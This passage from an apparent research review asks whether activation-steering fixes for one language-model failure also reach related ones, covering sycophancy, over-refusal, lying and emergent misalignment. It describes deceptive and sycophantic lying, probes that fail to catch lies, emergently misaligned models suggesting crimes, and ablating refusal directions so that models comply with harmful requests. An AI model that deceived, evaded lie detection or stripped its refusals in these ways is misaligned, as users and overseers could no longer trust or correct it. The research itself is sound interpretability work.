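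By the earlier ablation arithmetic, which squares the cosine, removing the false-agreement direction in an early layer would also remove about 98% of an activation along the true-agreement direction, compared with only 0.5% at layer 25. So the choice of layer could decide whether a fix for false agreement also makes the model reject true claims. An activation along the flattery direction would lose at most 4% at any layer.

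Steering gave a more direct test. The table shows the average change across layers, in percentage points, for the steered behaviour and for whichever of the other two behaviours changed more.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another | Share of layers that were selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
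| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

Vennemeyer and colleagues define selectivity as the change in the steered behaviour divided by the largest change in any other behaviour, with a minimum divisor of one point. They count a layer as selective if the steered behaviour changes by at least 3 points and selectivity is at least 3. Every behaviour had some selective layers in every model. The largest spillovers were on Llama, where steering genuine agreement changed another behaviour by 29% as much as it changed genuine agreement, and steering praise changed another by 20% as much as it changed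 praise.

The evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate is weaker than these figures suggest. The unsteered models already accepted nearly all the true claims and rejected nearly all the false ones, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered towards sycophantic agreement and away from genuine agreement. If a model had a single mechanism for agreeing, strengthening it would make the model accept false claims, but agreement with true claims could hardly rise because it was already near its maximum. Weakening the mechanism would make the model reject true claims, while its agreement with false claims would stay near zero. One mechanism could therefore produce what looks like a double dissociation.

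The separation of flattery from false agreement does not have this problem, since both had room to rise. But Vennemeyer and colleagues measured flattery narrowly, by having the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" and a classifier score the adjective. A model could pass this test and still praise users freely in ordinary replies.

Their test on SycophancyEval, a sycophancy benchmark, leaves both kinds of agreement room to rise or fall. It uses harder questions about common misconceptions, without filtering for what the model knows. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies and correctly agreed with a true claim in 6.2%. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered these rates by 4.5 and 0.2 points, and steering towards it raised them by 2.9 and 0.1 points. Steering along genuine agreement's own direction raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points,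 so it did have room to rise. This is better evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate, although the selectivity figures, 4.5 for sycophantic agreement and 2.9 for genuine agreement, are much lower than the best results on the simpler data.

The same test gives a rough estimate of coverage. Steering against praise left false agreement at 50.0%, so a flattery fix would have covered essentially none of it. Even the agreement fix removed only 9% of false agreement.

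Results were more mixed on SYCON-Bench, which has untemplated conversations where the user keeps pressing a false assumption. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement. But both directions increased the number of times the model changed its position by nearly the same amount (0.14 for sycophantic agreement and 0.10 for genuine agreement), and neither affected praise.

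### Giving in on facts and on opinions

False agreement may include more than one failure. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) distinguishes factual sycophancy, where a model drops a correct answer, from opinion sycophancy, where it drops a neutral position and adopts the user's view. In the paper's conversations, the user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant corrects or resists it, and the user pushes back with a phrase such as "That's completely incorrect." The model then either gives in or holds its position.

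For each type, they computed a direction from 500 replies in which the model gave in and 500 in which it did not. The cosine similarity between the two directions was +0.84 in Gemma-3-12B and −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. They then steered each type with its own direction and with the other type's. The table shows how many percentage points the rate of giving in moved as they varied the steering strength.

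| Model | Failure measured | Range with its own direction | Range with the other type's direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 68 | 64 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 80 | 82 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 22 | 11 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 59 | 19 | 0.32 |

In Gemma, the borrowed direction worked about as well as the purpose-built one. In Llama, it was half as effective for factual sycophancy and a third as effective for opinion sycophancy. Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the two types similarly and Llama represents them more separately.

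These ratios, like Tan and colleagues' relative steerability, compare two fixes on one failure. Llama's results look different when we compare one fix's effects on both failures. The factual direction moved factual sycophancy by 22 points and opinion sycophancy by 19, a ratio of 0.86. The opinion direction moved opinion sycophancy by 59 points and factual sycophancy by 11, a ratio of 0.19. A fix for factual sycophancy might therefore reduce opinion sycophancy nearly as much, mostly because it reduces factual sycophancy so little, while a fix for opinion sycophancy would leave most of the factual failure in place.

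Neither ratio exactly measures relative coverage. The ranges include steering in both directions and have no sign, so the ratios would be the same even if suppressing one failure made the other worse. That is a real possibility for Llama, whose cosine is slightly below zero.

Baez and colleagues also tested whether treating the types separately helps. On Llama, a single direction built from both types reduced factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% at best. Using the two directions together, each with its own strength, lowered these to 9% and 7%. Both results exclude settings that left too many replies unclear. The improvement for opinions is large enough to be useful, but some of it may come from having more combinations of strengths to try, and the two lowest rates may come from different combinations.

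The contrast between Gemma and Llama is a reason not to assume that a list of types from one model applies to another. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, found a similar difference in behaviour between Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. After giving a correct answer, Qwen switched to a wrong one 50% of the time when asked "Are you sure?" and 38% of the time when the user said the answer was upsetting. Llama switched 38% of the time after the question and 52% after the emotional appeal. They suggest that the two companies' training rewarded different kinds of deference, though they did not test this.

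### Artefacts that imitate separate or shared mechanisms

When a direction is computed from too little data, noise can look like a mechanism. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction that predicted, before the model replied, whether it would give in. They measured success by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With 52 replies to 13 questions, the direction scored 0.81 on the replies used to compute it but only 0.53 on held-out questions. With several hundred replies, the best held-out scores were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama. The method itself was sound, since it perfectly detected whether the user had pushed back at all.

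Random directions in a high-dimensional space have a cosine near zero, so a researcher who computed noisy directions for two failures might mistake the low cosine for evidence of separate mechanisms. The directions from Vennemeyer and colleagues are not just noise, since they changed the intended behaviours on held-out prompts. The factual direction that Baez and colleagues found in Llama is more doubtful because it had a fairly weak effect even on factual sycophancy. Any noise in it would pull its cosine with the opinion direction towards zero.

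Another problem is that the high cosine in Gemma may partly reflect a stock apology. In the sample replies that Baez and colleagues give, Gemma's sycophantic answers on both facts and opinions include a statement that the user is right to challenge it or push back. A classifier they trained on only the text of Gemma's replies identified the sycophantic ones with an AUC of 0.97 for facts and 0.91 for opinions. Probes that read the activations did only slightly better, at 0.98 and 0.93. In Llama, the probes had a larger advantage over the text classifier.

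Baez et al. and Vennemeyer et al. both took activations from the end of a finished reply, after the model had processed its wording. Aamir and Bin Adil took theirs before the reply began and used smaller models, which may explain why they found no usable direction.

The templates used by Vennemeyer and colleagues vary praise independently of the answer. This separates the two in the data, but it also means that their directions describe how the model represents compliments and false answers that someone else wrote. In natural conversation, a single tendency to please could produce both, and the templated data would contain little trace of it.

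### Separate directions with a shared cause

Types of sycophancy that are easy to tell apart inside a model can still depend on largely the same internal mechanisms. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) used personality traits to define three modes of sycophancy: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval and to avoid conflict. They prompted Gemma-2-9B to adopt each mode in 948 situations, and a probe identified the mode perfectly from layer 14 onwards. This is unsurprising, since the model received different instructions for each mode. However, a probe still reached 96.7% at layer 18 when only the situation encouraged each mode. The situations also differed in wording, so this result may partly reflect the text.

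Despite this separation, all three modes shared a dominant direction and differed mainly in smaller components. They also used largely the same attention heads. Of the 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other modes, and none was specific to approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. Removing the directions found for a mode had less than 7% of the effect of blanking out the whole layer. This is consistent with a shared cause that takes several distinguishable forms. If so, a fix that acts on the common direction might reduce all three modes, but Jain and colleagues have not yet tried steering along it.

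In Baez and colleagues' results for Gemma, a probe could distinguish factual from opinion conversations almost perfectly (AUC of at least 0.99), yet each type's direction also worked on the other. Being able to distinguish two failures by their activations is therefore poor evidence that a fix for one will leave the other unchanged.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Buchan asked Llama-3-8B about both sides of a topic, such as whether cats are better than dogs and whether dogs are better than cats. A model that agrees with both is probably deferring to the user. He then steered at layer 8 with a direction computed from all disagreement minus all agreement. Agreement fell by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, and by 14% on true statements, such as that the Earth is round. Both rates had started above 90%.

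The activations for the two kinds of agreement lay in clearly different subspaces, but the steering direction overlapped with both about equally. This is compatible with the findings of Vennemeyer and colleagues, because they found the two kinds nearly aligned in early layers, and Buchan's direction combined both kinds and acted in a fairly early layer. The harm also depended on the prompt. At half the strength, agreement with true statements fell by 3% when the prompt asked for a friend's opinion, but by 30% when the prompt was neutral.

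Two directions with low cosine similarity can also affect the same failure. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested directions for sceptical roles that were computed without any examples of sycophancy. According to Aamir and Bin Adil's summary, these achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction from a purpose-built sycophancy direction and preserved accuracy when the user was right, even though they were largely independent of that direction geometrically. Perhaps making a model more sceptical and making it less deferential change different steps in the same process.

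Where researchers intervene may also matter. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), Aamir and Bin Adil compared steering at several sites and reported that it worked only in a small set of middle-layer attention heads, even though probes could also detect sycophancy in the residual stream. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested only the residual stream, so behaviours they could steer separately there might still depend on the same heads.

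Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" without distinguishing its types because a direction picks up every behaviour in the examples. A developer who only wants to reduce both false agreement and flattery could therefore include both in the examples on purpose, and avoid the question of mechanism. Flattery would then be a second target rather than a neighbouring failure, so its decline would be weak evidence of whether the fix would reach a third failure that wasn't in the examples.

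Candidates for that third failure include emotional validation, accepting the user's framing of a problem, and mimicry, which Vennemeyer and colleagues mention but did not test. Their follow-up paper, *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), treats explicit praise and subtler affirmation, such as validation, as expressions of the same underlying tendency to flatter. If they are right, a fix for praise should also reduce validation. Steering against praise and measuring both would test this.

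## Single directions for refusal and for truth

Researchers first used a single label for sycophancy and later divided it, but for refusal and truthfulness they started by proposing that a single direction in the activations controls each behaviour. If they were right, it would be easy to predict which related failures a fix will cover, because a fix for one kind of needless refusal, or one kind of falsehood, would also act on whatever produces the other kinds.

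### The single-direction account of refusal

Arditi and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal. Removing one difference-in-means direction made models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These results suggested a simple way to correct over-refusal.

A model may also decline a request for reasons other than harm, such as when the task is beyond its abilities, the question assumes it has a body, or the user has left out information it needs. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether one direction accounts for all these refusals. They assembled 11 sets of prompts, which they call splits. Six concern safety or content policy, two concern the limits of what a model can do, two contain incomplete or ambiguous requests, and one contains harmless requests that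 sound dangerous. They computed a direction for each split from 32 of its prompts and 32 ordinary ones, in three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

The directions were related but distinct. On Gemma-2-9B, most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were close to zero. The safety splits resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. Removing a direction derived from safety prompts nearly ended over-refusal on benign prompts, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety splits. A direction pooled from all 11 splits suppressed refusal in every category.

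Most of the remaining 30% to 50% of refusals are correct, so they aren't a gap in coverage. A model asked what it had for breakfast, for example, should say that it doesn't eat. A developer trying to reduce over-refusal would want to keep these refusals, so the broader reach of the pooled direction is a drawback. A better test of coverage would be needless refusals on non-safety grounds, such as a model claiming that it cannot do something it can, but Joad and colleagues did not measure these.

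The same changes also weaken refusals of harmful requests, which is a much more serious problem. The paper is inconsistent about how large this effect is. According to the text, removing the safety direction alone makes refusal collapse on most of the safety splits. But in a test on prompts pooled from all the splits, removing that direction has a small effect, while removing the pooled direction has a large one. Either way, wide coverage is harmful when it extends to behaviours the developer wants.

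The directions looked almost interchangeable when they were added instead of removed. At the strength chosen for Gemma, each of the 11 directions made the model refuse at least 92% of the requests it should decline and at least 93% of those it should accept. Refusal rates this high leave little room for directions to differ, but Joad and colleagues report much the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals at lower strengths. The wording of the responses did differ. Directions from questions that treat the model as human made it stress that it was an AI, while directions from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

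To explain this, they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break an activation down into a small number of features. They found a core of refusal features that all the splits shared, and a longer list of features specific to one topic or style of refusal. The single direction therefore seems to have captured a common component, but not everything that leads a model to refuse.

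### Over-refusal and the refusals worth keeping

A fix for over-refusal has to preserve wanted refusals, and removing a general refusal direction is poorly suited to that. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary tasks with alarming content, such as judging the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?". They compared removing the general direction with a method that adapts the fix to the task.

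| Fix | Over-refusal, before and after | Wanted refusals, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| General refusal direction | 55% → 25% | 65% → 20% |
| Task-specific method | 55% → 0% | 65% → 30% |

The general fix removed 55% of the over-refusals but also 69% of the wanted refusals, so it did more harm than good. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 35% to 80%, which is a coverage of −129% if we treat such compliance as the neighbouring failure. The task-specific method eliminated over-refusal, but its coverage of harmful compliance was still −100%.

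These results also show that behaviour can change much more than the geometry predicts. At one middle layer, the over-refusal direction had a cosine of 0.41 with the general refusal direction. By the squared-cosine rule, ablating the general direction should remove about 17% of an activation along the over-refusal direction, but over-refusal fell by more than half. Maskey and colleagues argue that over-refusal has no common direction because it takes a different form in each task. However, their main dataset has only 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis, and they ran each evaluation only once.

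A model's admission that it does not know something is another kind of refusal worth keeping. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares it with refusal on safety grounds, using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. For example, a user might ask for the phone number of someone who does not exist, which the model cannot know, or of a real person whose privacy it should protect. Each of these prompts has a near-identical partner that the model can properly answer.

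Across six models, the cosine similarity between the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals peaked at 0.70 to 0.79. This is higher than most of the values that Joad and colleagues found, perhaps because the matched prompts removed differences in topic, and because Son and colleagues report the value from the layer where the directions were most similar. A probe trained on safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. Son and colleagues suggest that the model first determines that it will refuse, and determines the reason only later, in its upper layers.

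Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more of both kinds of answerable prompt, though the effect was much larger in the Llama model than in the Gemma one. The experiments did not test the reverse, which is what an over-refusal fix would do. If it works the same way, fixing over-refusal would also make a model admit ignorance less often and probably make up more answers. Anyone testing such a fix should therefore measure hallucination as well as safety.

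### A model family without a single refusal direction

The single-direction account does not hold for all models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that removing one direction eliminated refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and in OLMo-3-7B, a model from the research institute Ai2. It found no such direction in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

Even where the change worked, its side effects differed between models. Accuracy on moral judgements fell from 75% to 60% on Llama, but only from 75% to 73% on OLMo. Removing random directions from Llama left accuracy at about 75%, so the drop was not just a result of disturbing the activations.

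To find out why, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between matched harmful and harmless requests and measured how much of the change in the refusal signal carried over. In OLMo, refusal depended mostly on a narrow signal that a request was harmful. In Llama, it drew on much of the same moral content as the model's judgements, which would explain why removing refusal also damaged those judgements. GPT-OSS reasons in writing before it answers, and in tests on 7 and 10 prompts, changing that reasoning could switch the model between complying and refusing. There may be no single place to intervene on a decision that a model works out over many sentences, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

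### Misconceptions, hallucinations, sycophancy and lies

Another difficulty with the idea of a single direction for truth is that models say false things for different reasons. A model may repeat a common misconception it learned in training, or hallucinate details when it doesn't know the answer. It may also know the answer but agree with a mistaken user anyway, or deceive someone because its instructions or goals give it a reason to.

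In sycophancy and deception, the model has the correct answer available but says something else. A fix that made its statements match what it knows could correct both. It would not correct a misconception the model has fully absorbed, and it could help with hallucination only by making the model admit that it does not know. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) supports this distinction between honesty and accuracy. Most of the leading models it tested scored well on truthfulness benchmarks but had a substantial tendency to lie under pressure.

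*Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, a 2023 research post, computed a direction from 5,000 pairs of texts, with a model agreeing with a user's opinion in one text and disagreeing in the other. Subtracting the direction from Llama-2-7B improved the model's answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and adding it made them worse. For example, the model answered that fortune cookies came from China when the direction was added, and that nobody knew for certain where they came from when it was subtracted. The post concluded that deferring to users' opinions and repeating misconceptions share a direction.

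The result is interesting because TruthfulQA questions contain no user opinion to defer to. But the first scored evaluation covered only 200 questions, and the direction had a weaker effect on questions designed to elicit sycophancy than on TruthfulQA. One commenter asked for a comparison with unrelated directions. In TruthfulQA, what people commonly say often differs from the literal truth, so almost any disturbance might switch a model's answer from one to the other.

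Later work on sycophancy gives less reason to expect a general gain in truthfulness. The fix Buchan tested reduced agreement with true statements, but it could hardly reduce agreement with plainly false ones, which was already near zero.

### Detecting one kind of falsehood with a probe trained on another

Most of the evidence on whether a model represents truth in a single way comes from probes. If a probe trained on one kind of falsehood also detects another, the two have similar representations in the model's activations. This is weaker evidence than showing that a fix for one would correct the other, but it is easier to test.

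Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical claims. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others and on several existing tests of deception. The exception was sycophantic lying, where the model abandoned its own answer to a science or mathematics question to match a user who claimed expertise. The probes scored an AUC of about 0.55 on these lies, barely better than guessing.

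But a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, including sycophancy. This is the best evidence for the universal view, because it shows that a general truth direction exists even when probes trained on a single type fail to transfer. Ying and colleagues also isolated directions that worked for only one type, and they conclude that general and specific directions coexist.

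Training seems to affect how much the types overlap. Probes trained on factual, logical, fictional and definitional statements detected sycophantic lying with an AUC of 0.74 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model before chat training, and 0.62 in the chat version.

Probes can also transfer for reasons unrelated to truth. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers in science and history, but warns that the probe may have learned the template common to all the lies. A failure to transfer can also be misleading. Ying and colleagues' probe for a setting in which the user expects false statements scored well below chance on ordinary facts. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cautions against inferring from this that the model represents truth differently in that setting. If a probe is trained only on answers that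 the context called for, the data can't distinguish "true" from "what the context calls for", and the probe may have learned to detect the second.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble with wording in *The Geometry of Lies*. They computed a difference-in-means direction from models playing honest and deceptive characters, so it used no labelled lies from the tests. On three of four models, the direction ranked lies across a varied benchmark better than probes trained on a single dataset, but it failed on the fourth, a Qwen model.

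In one dataset, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, even though it has been shown to know it. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of this kind, so checking whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUC of 0.916. When Al Zami and colleagues compared only lies and honest denials with identical wording, the character-based directions did no better than random directions on Llama. Much of the directions' apparent ability to detect these lies came from recognising the sentence "I do not know the answer."

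Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue for type-specific detection in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B by pairing the same factual statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest, and varied the kind of dishonesty they asked for. A standard probe averaged an AUC of 0.689 over ten datasets. The best single replacement raised the average to 0.721, while choosing the best type of probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The largest gain was on lies about known facts told under pressure, where a probe trained on that kind of dishonesty scored 0.697, compared with 0.374 for the standard probe.

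However, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of 23 probes for each dataset after seeing the results, so some of the improvement will be luck. In their tests on synthetic data, where they knew the type of deception in advance, matched probes often beat the standard one. This is better support for the type-specific view, though a developer could only choose a matched probe if they knew what type of deception to expect.

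Neither view yet offers a dependable detector for unfamiliar lies. In work Anthropic published in August 2026, when lies differed from those in training, lie detectors fine-tuned on models' own lies barely outperformed asking a model to judge. Some older results are also hard to interpret because, as Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?*, models trained to lie often do not believe the opposite of what they say. In those cases, a truth probe would have no lie to find.

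### Correcting one kind of falsehood with a direction built on another

Fewer studies have tested whether the fix transfers. The most direct test, *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026), compared how Llama-3.1-70B deceived when told to and when a scenario only gave it an incentive. It measured fabrication (inventing facts) and omission (withholding them) separately. The table shows how deceptive a judge model rated the replies, from 0 to 100, before and after steering towards honesty.

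| Deception measured | Unsteered | Steered with a direction from the same setting | Steered with a direction from the other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous fabrication | 6.2 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Spontaneous omission | 49.7 | 14.0 | 17.4 |
| Instructed fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Instructed omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |

The direction from instructed omission lowered the instructed score by 82% and the spontaneous score by 65%, a relative coverage of 0.79. The direction from spontaneous omission has a relative coverage of 0.69. So each fix largely carried over to the other kind of deception. Instructed deception is much easier to produce in a laboratory, and the fix built on it also reduced the spontaneous kind that matters in use.

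The unsteered model rarely fabricated anything spontaneously, so Luikham also analyzed just the scenarios where it had. Steering with the instructed direction made 97% of these replies honest, and the spontaneous direction 86%, but random directions also made 35% honest, which is high for a control. Some of these replies might have been honest on a second attempt without steering, and a developer who skipped the control would have credited the fix with those too.

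Probes showed the opposite pattern. Those trained on spontaneous deception identified instructed deception with 98% balanced accuracy, while those trained on instructed deception identified spontaneous deception with 89%. At the last token of the prompt, probes could hardly detect spontaneous deception (53%, where chance is 50%), yet the directions computed there were the best for steering. The spontaneous and instructed directions at that token were almost perpendicular at the layer where Luikham compared them (cosines of 0.05 and 0.01), but each still reduced deception in the other setting. A developer who had relied on either the probe or the cosine would have wrongly predicted little coverage. However, these results come from one model, and Luikham steered at earlier layers than the one where he measured the cosines.

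Other work suggests that one honesty fix can work on several kinds of deception. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) averaged an honesty direction over different types of task and applied it when a model acting as an agent seemed likely to deceive. Of 216 runs that had been deceptive, 121 became honest and 7 became unusable. The average included examples from those task types, so the result does not show that the fix would work on an unfamiliar type. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* gives examples of Llama-3.3-70B telling the truth under a malicious system prompt, in a game that rewards lying, and after training to hide an odd behaviour. These are selected transcripts, so they show only that such a fix can work in all three settings.

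The results were less encouraging when Ying and colleagues tested truth directions on factual questions. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and compared the probability it gave the correct answer with the probability it gave a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one type of truth raised the log of the ratio between these probabilities by 0.05 on average, which is an increase of about 5% in the ratio. The general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07, and the direction from sycophantic lying lowered it further. The 2023 post would suggest the opposite, although the models, tests and measures all differ.

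Ying and colleagues suggest that general truth directions may be good for monitoring but not for steering. Luikham's results suggest that this is too broad, at least for deception. Both studies better fit a narrower reading, in which one fix can reduce both instructed and spontaneous deception because both involve a model departing from information it has, whereas answering a factual question correctly depends on what the model knows. However, the steering effects in Ying and colleagues' experiment were small and mostly reinforced answers the model already favoured, so they are weak evidence on whether steering can correct real misconceptions.

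Hallucination may not be a single failure either, since Siu and colleagues found that a fix for one form of it could worsen another. None of these steering experiments applied one honesty fix to a single model and then measured its effects on all of misconceptions, hallucination, sycophantic agreement and deception. Until someone does, a developer has some reason to expect an honesty fix that works on one kind of deception to work on others, but very little reason to expect it to make the model more accurate.

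## Carrying a fix between models trained to misbehave in different ways

Most of the failures discussed so far arose in ordinary training, so nobody knows for certain which of them share an origin. Researchers can avoid this problem by causing the failures themselves. They fine-tune several copies of one model on different kinds of harmful data, build a fix on one copy, and test whether it also works on the others.

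The failure in these experiments is usually *emergent misalignment*, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained models to write code with security flaws. The models gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, in about 20% of replies to eight selected questions and 6% of replies to a wider set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

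Training on bad advice has a similar effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice and then asked it for quick ways to make money. It suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Other researchers have trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports.

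These copies are useful for studying coverage because they all started from the same weights, so a researcher can ablate one copy's direction from another without translating it. The first copy's misalignment is then the target failure, and the second's is the neighbouring failure. If directions from different copies are interchangeable, one fix might cover failures with quite different origins. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* compares the alternative to whack-a-mole, with developers suppressing one misbehaviour after another without knowing whether they have found them all.

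Most of these studies measure misalignment the same way. A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and a reply counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. A fix that makes the model incoherent will therefore lower the rate of misaligned replies, so researchers have to check coherence separately.

Emergent misalignment is also less common than its fame suggests. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), six of the open models trained on insecure code never showed it, and by Nadaf's count only 2 of 12 showed it consistently. The rest of this section therefore applies only to models that do become misaligned.

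### One direction, several misaligned models

The clearest success is an experiment by Soligo and colleagues, which Nadaf describes. They computed a difference-in-means direction from one misaligned copy of Qwen2.5-14B. Ablating the direction at every layer cut that copy's misalignment from 17% to 0.25%, a 98.5% reduction, and ablating it at a single layer cut misalignment to 4%. Ablating the same direction in two copies trained on other data removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment. Dividing these reductions by the 98.5% reduction in the original copy gives a relative coverage of about 0.91 and 0.79.

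Directions computed separately from each copy had cosine similarities above 0.8 at nearly every layer. By the squared-cosine rule, ablating one should remove at least 64% of an activation along another. The behavioural results roughly match that prediction in this case.

Wang and colleagues found a feature shared by models trained on a wider range of data. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features whose activity had risen most in nine misaligned copies of GPT-4o, then steered with 1,000 of them to see which changed behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. It was active in every misaligned copy they examined, and the size of its increase perfectly separated misaligned copies from well-behaved ones. Steering away from it reduced misalignment in copies trained on insecure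 code and in copies trained on bad advice.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports a looser kind of similarity. In four models, harmful fine-tuning amplified features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play, and suppressed features related to refusal and empathy. But the researchers sorted the features into these categories by hand, and a fix for one model may not work on another even if both have sarcasm features.

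Nadaf looked for structure shared across four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same reply after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each domain. The average overlap between these subspaces was 0.51, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. Code fitted the shared pattern almost as well as the advice domains.

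Some of this overlap may come from the method, since the contrast between a reckless and a careful speaker was much the same in every domain. Contrasts in writing style overlapped even more, at 0.80, which Nadaf attributes to style being similar across topics. But style does not fully explain the overlap, because about 82% of the shared reckless-versus-careful subspace lay outside the shared style subspace.

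Removing the subspace was also a weak fix for a copy of the model that was already misaligned. Removing it as the model generated replies eliminated 36% of the misalignment, and removing a random subspace had almost no effect. Nadaf had much more success removing the shared subspace throughout training. So a structure can be common to several domains and still account for only about a third of the failure once training is over.

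### Shared attention heads

Copies of a model could have similar directions even if different parts of the network produced those directions. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for those parts among the attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention block.

Researchers trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, each on a different kind of harmful advice (medical, financial or sports), and computed a misalignment direction for each copy. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from a misaligned copy into the original model, and measured how far this moved the original's activations in that copy's misalignment direction. Of the 368 heads they ranked, three were in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three top fives would be below 0.1%.

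To test whether the heads affect behaviour, they replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the outputs of the same heads in the original model. The table shows the share of misaligned replies.

| Copy trained on | Unchanged | Its top five heads reverted | Five random heads reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
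| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random figures are averages over ten sets of heads drawn from the same layers as the top five. Reverting the top five produced less misalignment than reverting any of these sets, and did not make the replies less coherent. Accuracy on 30 simple mathematics questions changed by at most one answer. In a copy trained on good medical advice, reverting the medical copy's five heads barely changed the model's preference between aligned and misaligned replies.

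These results come from only nine prompts, with 16 replies to each. The unchanged copies also misbehaved more on these prompts than on a larger set of 168, where they misbehaved 27% to 35% of the time. For the medical copy, the advantage over random heads was 10.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 20.2, so the true effect could be very small.

Haseeb and Tahir reverted each copy's own top five heads, so that experiment did not test whether a fix for one copy would work in another. They came closer when they transplanted the three shared heads' outputs from one misaligned copy into another. They first reverted these heads in the receiving copy, which weakened its preference for misaligned replies, and then measured how much of the lost preference the donor's outputs restored. The average ranged from 59% (medical donor, financial recipient) to 119% (sports donor,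 medical recipient).

The heads therefore function similarly in the three copies. But this test used fixed replies that the medical copy had written, and measured which were more probable under the model. It does not show how much misalignment a fix built on one copy's heads would remove from another copy's own replies.

### Directions that fail to transfer

The directions are less similar when one of the copies has learned from insecure code. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, computed directions from copies of Olmo-3.1-32B. The medical and financial directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.77, in line with the earlier results. The insecure-code direction had a cosine similarity of 0.18 with the financial direction and −0.04 with the medical one.

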